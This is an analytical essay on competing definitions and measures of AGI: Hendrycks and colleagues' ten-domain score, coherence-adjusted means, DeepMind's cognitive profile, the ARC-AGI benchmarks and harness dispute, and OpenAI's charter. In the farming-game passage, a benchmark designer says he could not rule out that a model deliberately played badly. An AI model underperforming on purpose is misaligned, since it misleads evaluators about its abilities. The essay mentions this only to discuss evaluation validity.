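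Both models also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Their retrieval scores came entirely from fluency tasks, such as listing uses for a pencil.

Both models score zero on long-term memory storage, despite knowing far more than any person, because they keep nothing from a conversation once it has ended. They acquired their knowledge in training, which fixes the numbers inside the model. After that, new information reaches the model only through its context window, the text (and, for some models, images or sound) that it can process at one time. The storage tasks require the model to remember earlier conversations, for example to summarise the end of a draft novel that the user showed it yesterday, or to format a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this limitation to amnesia and consider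 it perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI.

The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model against it by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient for a pass, and they advise rewording questions in case a developer trained its model on the originals. Using tasks keeps the definition from going out of date but leaves a lot to the grader's judgment, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different scores.

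In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no model from 2026 had an official score. The 57% figure describes a system from the summer of 2025 and does not measure how far current models are from AGI.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

The AGI score is an ordinary average, so every point counts the same wherever a system earns it. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could look general under this rule while failing completely at something essential. He proposes to use a family of averages called generalised means. If s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub> are the scores in n domains, each between 0 and 1, the generalised mean with power p is

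M<sub>p</sub> = [(1/n) Σ s<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>]<sup>1/p</sup>

When p = 1, M<sub>p</sub> is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p = −1, it is the harmonic mean. As p approaches −∞, it approaches the lowest score.

A lower power p gives uneven systems a lower overall score. A system that scores 50% in each of two domains gets 50% overall whatever the power. One that scores 90% and 10% gets 50% with p = 1, 40% with p = ½, 30% with p = 0 and 18% with p = −1.

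The next table applies these means to the published scores. The last column repeats a thought experiment from Fourati, in which GPT-5's memory storage score rises from 0% to 30% of the available marks and nothing else changes.

| Power | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| ½ | 15% | 49% | 57% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 0% | 54% |
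| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is 0 because one of the scores is 0. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces every zero with a floor of one in a million to avoid this. He also starts from a total of 58%, which makes a small difference. He describes the floor as too small to affect the scores, but a floor of one in a thousand would give about 31%, and a floor of one in a billion about 8%.

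Rather than choose one power, Fourati averages M<sub>p</sub> over all powers from −1 to 1:

½ ∫<sub>−1</sub><sup>1</sup> M<sub>p</sub> dp

This coherence-adjusted score is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. It depends much less on the floor. GPT-5 would get about 22% with no floor and about 28% with a floor of one in a thousand.

The choice of range matters more. For powers of 0 and below, a single zero makes the mean zero or nearly zero, so half of the range adds almost nothing to the score of any system with one missing ability. A system that was perfect in nine domains but had no long-term storage would score less than 40%. Giving GPT-5 a modest amount of long-term storage, as in the table, raises its coherence-adjusted score from 24% to about 54%, but raises its arithmetic mean by only three points. GPT-5's coherence-adjusted score therefore largely measures whether it can form new memories.

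Fourati justifies this strictness by arguing that mental abilities depend on one another. For instance, reasoning needs working memory, and lasting learning needs memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree, since they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. That comparison fits badly with their method of adding up the scores. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but with no memory storage would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

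But it isn't plausible that all ten domains are equally indispensable. A deaf mathematician would score close to zero on auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Yet her geometric mean would be about 0, and her coherence-adjusted score would be under 40% even if she were perfect at everything else. Her arithmetic mean would be more sensible, at up to 90%, but someone who could never remember a new face could get the same score. Any formula that treats every domain alike has this problem, so distinguishing these two people requires a judgment about which abilities the others depend on.

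Fourati also points out that his 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, where one version of GPT-5 got about 18% and another about 10%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to agree, and he uses a different benchmark for the GPT-4 comparison.

### Ten equal shares

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, but they say that other weightings could be reasonable. CHC theory does not imply that hearing matters as much as reasoning. Within the domains, the weights vary, so that transcribing speech counts for 4% of the total AGI score and planning counts for 1%.

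Using ten domains is itself a choice. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) works from the same theory but includes sensory and motor abilities, and it concludes that a system without them falls short of the full human range. Older versions of CHC treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and weighted the nine remaining domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for long-term memory and 61% overall. Its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 54% with no change in the model or its answers. Such changes affect the ordinary average fairly little (leaving out speed would put GPT-5 at 60%), but stricter formulas can depend almost entirely on where psychologists draw the line between two abilities.

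### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that has no overall score. They objected that earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked good comparisons with real people. Their list draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on testing. Eight of its ten faculties are basic:

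- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a habitual response

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

DeepMind's faculties only partly overlap with the 2025 list. That list has no separate domains for metacognition or social cognition, though Hendrycks and colleagues test some social skills under other headings. Speed is not one of DeepMind's faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues still want testers to record it.

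Their main contribution is a standard of evidence. Testers should keep the questions private, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and results. Each faculty needs several tasks that vary in format and in difficulty for people, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. The human baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who complete the same tasks. The system's percentiles against this baseline on the ten faculties form its cognitive profile. Testers should also report the uncertainty of each percentile, because a model can give very different answers to the same question on different occasions, and a test meant for attention may measure something else.

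The framework has no total score, but Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence. This implies a stricter standard than anything in the 2025 score, and one close to Fourati's extreme case in which only the lowest score counts.

Averaging is also a problem within a single ability. To compare a system's memory with people's, a tester has to combine its results on several kinds of memory, which in DeepMind's list include knowledge of the world, memory of particular events, and remembering to do something later. A model that knows a great deal about the world but remembers nothing from yesterday could easily score above the median adult on memory overall. Hendrycks and colleagues would report the same model's zero for memory storage as a separate score.

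### Building the tests

When Burnell and colleagues published the framework, they judged existing benchmarks inadequate for it. Many were public, and they left large gaps in the testing of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. The researchers therefore announced a competition to design new tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. The month-long contest was held on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, and offered $200,000 in prizes.

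One entry for executive functions, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), asked models to draw up staff rotas with between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill. A conventional program can compute the best possible rota, so each answer gets a mark out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 on the small problems, 98.9 on the medium ones and 53.8 on the large ones. The average across all the models tested fell from 81.5 to 28.6. These scores show where planning starts to break down, but not how the models compare with people. Hardly anyone could fill 3,360 slots well by hand, so 53.8 might be better than the whole human sample.

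A prize-winning entry on the same faculty instead used games that people find easy. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an essay by one of its two designers, describes a farming game in which the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. In one run, the model Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake but kept building. In a second game, the player has to find out which creatures beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until about the thirteenth, shortly before the rules reversed.

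All five people who tried the games found them trivial, which shows that the games are easy for some people. But DeepMind's protocol requires a large representative sample, without which percentiles can't be calculated. The designer is also unsure whether the results measure ability alone, because scores depend on how well the prompt brings out a model's abilities, and he could not rule out that a model was playing badly on purpose.

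The results came out on 1 June. According to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the trade site nocode.tech, one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark that tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece is mostly about another winning entry, which commenters on an online forum accused of being AI-generated. Being AI-generated wouldn't make the benchmark a bad test, but the accusation illustrates why the framework calls for independent audits. Building a cognitive profile from the competition's tests would still require somebody to choose among them, keep the questions private and give them to a proper sample of adults.

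In November, Google DeepMind added a benchmark for a different kind of weakness. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it has 544 prompts and checks whether a model answers simple everyday questions correctly every time. Whether a model succeeds once or every time matters for any definition based on what a system "can" do. A model that gets each easy question right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of answering twenty of them without a mistake.

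### Do human factors carry over to machines?

Both frameworks assume that categories developed for people are useful for describing AI. Burnell and colleagues expect these categories to fit AI imperfectly and say that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines.

A list of human abilities based on factor analysis could leave out something that all people share and a machine lacks. Factor analysis explains how people differ, so an ability that every adult had to exactly the same degree would produce no correlations and therefore no factor, however important it was.

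Researchers can also run the analysis on AI models, treating each model like a person. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who expected the benchmark scores of language models to group into CHC factors such as reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. The scores did not group this way, but a simpler model with two factors fitted acceptably, and one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in results. This general factor resembles Spearman's g, but it may largely reflect bigger models being better at most things, since Ilić and Gignac also found that capabilities rise together with the amount of computing used in training.

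A more technical objection concerns measurement invariance, the requirement that a test measure the same thing in two groups before anyone compares their scores. In the earlier formula, the loadings must at least be the same for both groups, and stricter versions also require that a person and a machine of equal ability get equal scores on average. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that unless we check this, we can't interpret a model's score on a human test as evidence of the same underlying trait. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that when models take human questionnaires, their answers often group by the direction in which the items are scored rather than by the traits the questionnaires are meant to measure.

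The evidence from questionnaires is less worrying for tests of ability. Personality tests have no right answers, whereas a model that solves a calculus problem has solved it, however it did so. But the same test can still measure different abilities in people and models. Someone who can repeat twenty random digits has an exceptional memory, while a language model that does so is copying text that is still in its input. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that these equal scores hide GPT-5's much better handling of long documents.

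A cognitive profile is a reasonably good record of which tasks a system can do, but a less reliable guide to how it will perform on others. Psychologists can predict a good deal about how a person will reason elsewhere from a few puzzles, because a century of data connects the two. Researchers still have to establish that connection for machines, and until they do, testers need many more tasks to support the same conclusion.

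### Does a notebook count as memory?

Long-term storage is where the definition is most sensitive to how a system works. Developers can already work around weak storage by putting a large amount of earlier material into the context window or letting the model search a database of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", meaning that a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that build up weeks of material. Search can find facts, but in their view it can't replace a store of experience that keeps changing. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a component that continually adjusts the model itself.

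Burnell and colleagues focus on how well a system keeps track of information over time and deliberately take no position on the mechanism. They note that the distinction between short-term and long-term memory comes from the human brain and may not apply to AI.

Their argument is stronger, because the 2025 tasks test behaviour. A system that saves notes and looks them up can give you the address you mentioned this morning. If the definition requires only that an AI match a person, it's hard to see why using notes should disqualify it, particularly when people keep diaries. The practical objections to notes and long contexts are still good, but they are predictions about performance that a harder test could check. A tester could correct a system's work every day for a month and see whether it still made the same mistakes in the fifth week. Notes that are good enough for recalling an address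 may not be enough to prevent those mistakes. The people in the comparison group should have notebooks too, under DeepMind's rule that people and systems get the same tools.

### What a full score would predict

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A system could score 100% and still lack the specialist knowledge that employers pay for, just as a well-educated adult still needs training to become an accountant. Such a person is worth hiring largely because they can learn the job, which is a reason to take the zero for storage more seriously than its 10% weight suggests.

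Psychologists have long had evidence linking people's test results to their success at work. The designer of the farming game points out that hardly any such evidence exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty on their list to matter in practice, so a system that plans poorly, for example, would struggle with long projects, but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate this. They recommend testing a system directly on the job it will do.

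A low score does not rule out large effects either. Hendrycks and colleagues think that systems able to engineer a pandemic pathogen and systems able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks could arrive before or after AGI. Neither would need musical ability, and a system that completed an attack in one afternoon might not need to remember anything from earlier days.

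## AGI as the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks

A cognitive profile records what a system can do when it is tested. Some researchers think intelligence is instead the ability to handle tasks one has not prepared for. By this standard, a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up each position in a stored table has skill but no intelligence. A child who works out the rules after watching two games shows some intelligence, even if she doesn't yet play well.

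### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the most general definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they write it as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

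The agent's intelligence, Υ, is therefore its expected reward added up over every environment, with simple environments counting for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent can't score well without learning, even though the formula has no separate term for it. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, and a fixed routine that earns rewards in one will fail in many others.

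No program can calculate Υ. To be sure of K(μ), you would have to know that no shorter program also simulates the environment. Some of the shorter programs may run forever, and no general method can tell which. Finding a shorter program that simulates the environment lowers your estimate of K(μ), but you can't know when to stop looking. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can give almost any agent a very high or very low score.

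Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which would need unlimited computing power. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, call this agent universal AI and place it at the top of a scale, above ASI, which is above AGI. The formula defines intelligence in general but doesn't set the point on the scale where AGI begins, and nobody has a human score to compare a system with.

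### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Legg and Hutter's measure gives an agent credit for its rewards however it came by its abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a simplified form, a task contributes

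skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has practised. Chollet's full formula averages this quantity over a chosen range of tasks and over the different ways of training a system for each one.

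Suppose two systems become equally good at a new game, with skill 1 and difficulty 0.6. One starts with 0.1 units of relevant knowledge and needs 0.2 units of experience, so its score is 1 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other has practised on thousands of similar games, so its relevant knowledge and experience add up to 6 and its score is 0.6/6 = 0.1. The practice also makes the new game less unfamiliar, which should lower the difficulty value and reduce the score further.

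Chollet also defined these quantities in terms of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. But researchers can build tests that limit priors and experience, and then compare systems with people. In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that runs such tests. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

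Chollet's formula has no term for computing power. Michael Timothy Bennett (2025), by contrast, treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, including computation, memory and energy. He treats AGI as an "artificial scientist" that can plan its own experiments, learn about cause and effect, and judge when to stop exploring and use what it knows. If two systems learn a rule equally well from the same ten examples, but one uses a laptop and the other occupies a data centre for a week, they are equally intelligent by Chollet's formula, while the laptop system is more intelligent by Bennett's definition.

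### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published his definition along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. As *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes it, each task typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling every closed shape with red. The test-taker has two attempts to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

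Every task has a different rule, so remembering old answers should help little. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic ideas about objects, shapes and small numbers that children usually have by age four. They require no language or specialised facts. Relying only on core knowledge is meant to hold constant what Chollet calls priors, and giving only a handful of examples limits experience.

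How easy the puzzles are depends on who tries them. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. But when *H-ARC* (2024) gave the 400 public evaluation tasks to 948 people recruited online, with about ten people trying each task, the average score was 64.2%.

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as they improved at most other tests. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the breakthrough in late 2024 to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. ARC Prize released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for those in ARC-AGI-1. In sessions with 407 participants, described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), at least two people solved each puzzle. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

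Part of this progress may have come from practice. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as plain numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, the colour code the puzzles use. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had been trained on plenty of ARC material, though they could not say how much this helped or whether it was deliberate. A developer could go further and have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. This would make the private puzzles familiar even if nobody had leaked them.

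### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains the controls, the rules or how to win. In one game, a key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a small pattern in the corner. Most games take a few minutes. The early levels are easy, and in the later ones the player has to combine what they have learned.

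The developers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from the others. They regard two games as too similar if a program that solves both is less than half as long as separate programs for each. This test roughly applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models through the companies' servers. It reserves the last 55 for its competition.

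The score for each level is (h/a)², capped at 115%, where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the AI takes. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system's total score can't exceed the combined share of the levels it completes. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each level scores 25%.

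The score measures how much experience of the game a model needs. It does not count computation, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty.

### What "100% for humans" means

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study behind this figure, which tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants attended 90-minute sessions and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with no instructions and no hint that the games were a test for AI.

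At least two people solved each of the 135 games, partly because ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that failed this requirement. But in the published results for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 individual attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of fourteen solved another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the official scale.

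The baseline h for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. A system that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical participant.

### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring. According to the same analysis, Opus 4.7 noticed early in the painting game that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but never combined the two facts. The models often mistook a game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they passed a level by luck and carried a mistaken theory into the next.

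*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best verified score was still only 1.5% on 30 June. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses old material when the history becomes too long.

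ARC Prize's list of results gives nearly perfect scores for several models by November but does not label the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores with both harnesses for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, but only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Date on ARC Prize's list | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
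| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% (inferred) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

The higher scores for Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra came from the Provider Adapter. Claude Fable 5.2's listed score of 97.7% almost certainly did too, since the model scored 81.2% with the Standard harness. The 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and the 96.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol fit the same pattern. None of the four models in the table has come close to 100% with the Standard harness.

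### Which harness is fair?

The dispute over harnesses began in July. The official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

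ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness supplied a human strategy that happened to suit some games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet distinguished such harnesses from general settings that are available to every customer and not designed for the test. He accepted these as long as testers report them along with the cost.

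Chollet's distinction seems right, and it makes the Provider Adapter the better test of whether a system can learn a new game. Preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the game, and the people in the study could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier. The Standard harness also measures how well a model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to cope with the Standard harness, and that a common interface makes it easier to compare companies.

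Astra's results suggest that note-taking matters a lot. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning effort setting, including none. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% at the low setting. Perhaps a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

Two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same harness. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase for two months.

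### What the high scores show

Leading systems can now work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games and win them with little trial and error. When Astra used the Provider Adapter at its highest effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar result for its own agent, which cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and typically used 77% of the baseline number of actions on them. Low scores seem to come mostly from games that a system never understood.

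Researchers disagree about why systems fail to understand the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the obstacle is perception, because models struggle to see objects and shapes in a grid of numbers. ARC Prize had rejected this explanation because models could solve some of the games once a harness gave them the right strategy. Those models could perceive the games well enough to solve them, but a good strategy might also help a model know what to look for. If perception is the main obstacle, the early scores were a weaker measure of learning than they appeared to be.

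High scores also don't measure how much a model practised beforehand. Keeping the games private protects against memorised answers, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same type. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems trained this way, but it can't inspect a company's training data, and it doesn't discuss whether Astra had such training in its account of the model. Chollet's formula puts such practice in the denominator, so two models with the same score could differ enormously in intelligence as he defines it.

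ARC Prize looks for this kind of overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. The comparison is hard to interpret because the technical report describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

A system can also do well on the test without being general. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6%, using a system built for these games. It scored higher than Astra did with the Standard harness, and nobody would call it an AGI. Astra's score means more because the same model can also write software and prove theorems, but much of the evidence for its generality comes from outside ARC.

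The definitions differ most on cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. At the completion rate for the public games, and with the bonus, that comes to roughly $35 for each game solved, about a tenth of Astra's cost. The gap in energy is larger. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost 0.067 cents. Even if electricity made up only 1% of Astra's cost, the model would use about 5,000 times as much energy as the brain. That energy use would count heavily against Astra under Bennett's definition, but it doesn't affect the ARC-AGI-3 score, although ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

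The test also leaves out most of what people learn. Someone who learns a game on Monday can usually play it on Friday, but the harness keeps a model's notes and reasoning only until the end of a game. A system could therefore score 100% without long-term memory storage, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. And "any skill a human can" acquire includes languages, trades and professions that take years to learn and have unclear goals and changing rules. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are predictable and have fixed goals. It regards Astra as meaningful progress but does not claim that the model is an AGI, and says it made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

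### Have the goalposts moved?

Some of ARC Prize's publicity could be read as saying that a system that passed its test would be AGI. In April, Semafor covered ARC-AGI-3 under the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize introduced its human study by saying that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human", and called the data "the receipt" for its claim that AGI had not arrived. Five months after Semafor's report, a model beat the human baseline, and ARC Prize said that this was not AGI either.

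The two statements are compatible. If AGI requires learning any skill as efficiently as people do, a system that fails at simple games is not an AGI, but winning them meets only one of many requirements. In December 2024, before either of the later tests came out, Chollet had also proposed a broader criterion, by which AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Applying that criterion involves making a new test after each success. ARC Prize did change the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 after previewing it, but the change helped the models, because it lowered the baseline from the second-best player to the median player.

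So the charge is wrong about the definition, but it does point to a weakness in the criterion. No finite set of tests can show that a task of the right kind is impossible to create. We can only observe that the designers have stopped finding one, which depends on how hard and how imaginatively they look. The criterion would be more useful if ARC Prize said in advance how long designers must search without success before it accepts that AGI has arrived.

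The next test may give the critics a better case. After Astra's results, ARC Prize said it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target an "invention gap" by requiring new ideas as well as the application of known ones. The organisers argue that AI can now work through open problems once somebody has formalised them. They cite a mathematician's use of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

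Everyday invention, such as making up a game that children enjoy or finding a new use for a broken tool, could be a fair test of AGI. But if ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that few people ever have, it will no longer be easy for regular humans, and it will compare AI with exceptional learners instead of ordinary ones. ARC Prize can check whether the tasks are easy enough as it did with the games, by having members of the public try them and counting how many succeed.

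## AGI as the ability to do economically valuable work

Some definitions of AGI are based on the work people pay for. The best known is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of the company's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". A 2023 OpenAI post describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work.

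The charter's definition is attractive because wages and prices already exist, so nobody has to work out from first principles which abilities matter. But anyone applying it must first decide what almost every word in it means.

### Reading the charter closely

"Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. Imagine an economy of 100 people who work the same hours. Forty of them work in offices for $50 an hour, and the other sixty cook, clean, build and care for people for $25 an hour. A government database lists 500 kinds of task, and the office workers do 300 of them. Suppose an AI outperforms people at all of the office work but can do none of the other work. The office work makes up 60% of the tasks, 40% of the hours and 57% of the wages. The AI is therefore an AGI if "most" refers to tasks or wages, but not if it refers to hours.

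If physical work doesn't count, the same system outperforms people at all the work under consideration. The charter doesn't settle whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI meant to exclude it, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. But the closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2018, when it wrote the charter and still employed roboticists.

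The list of valuable work also changes over time. In 1800 most people farmed, and machines now do most of what those farmers did, so by the standards of 1800 machines already outperform humans at most work. People moved into new jobs, as human calculators did after electronic ones arrived. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remote Labor Index* that AI may be different, because a system that could do all of today's remote work without having been tuned to those jobs would probably have the general abilities to do new jobs as they appeared. The date of the list would then matter less, but only because the system is general, which the charter doesn't require. The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a thousand narrow programs, each the best in the world at one occupation, could satisfy it together.

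"Outperform humans" is also ambiguous. Morris and colleagues equate the charter's threshold with Exceptional AGI, which assumes a system must outperform nearly everyone in the trade. If it only has to outperform the typical worker, the threshold is much closer to Competent AGI.

The charter doesn't mention cost either. If a system drafted better contracts than a lawyer who charges $1,000, but used $5,000 worth of computing on each one, hardly any client would use it. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in surveys of AI researchers, requires machines to be cheaper than human workers as well as better. It seems reasonable to leave cost out of a definition of ability, since prices can fall quickly without any change in what a system can do, but leaving it out of a prediction about jobs would be a serious mistake.

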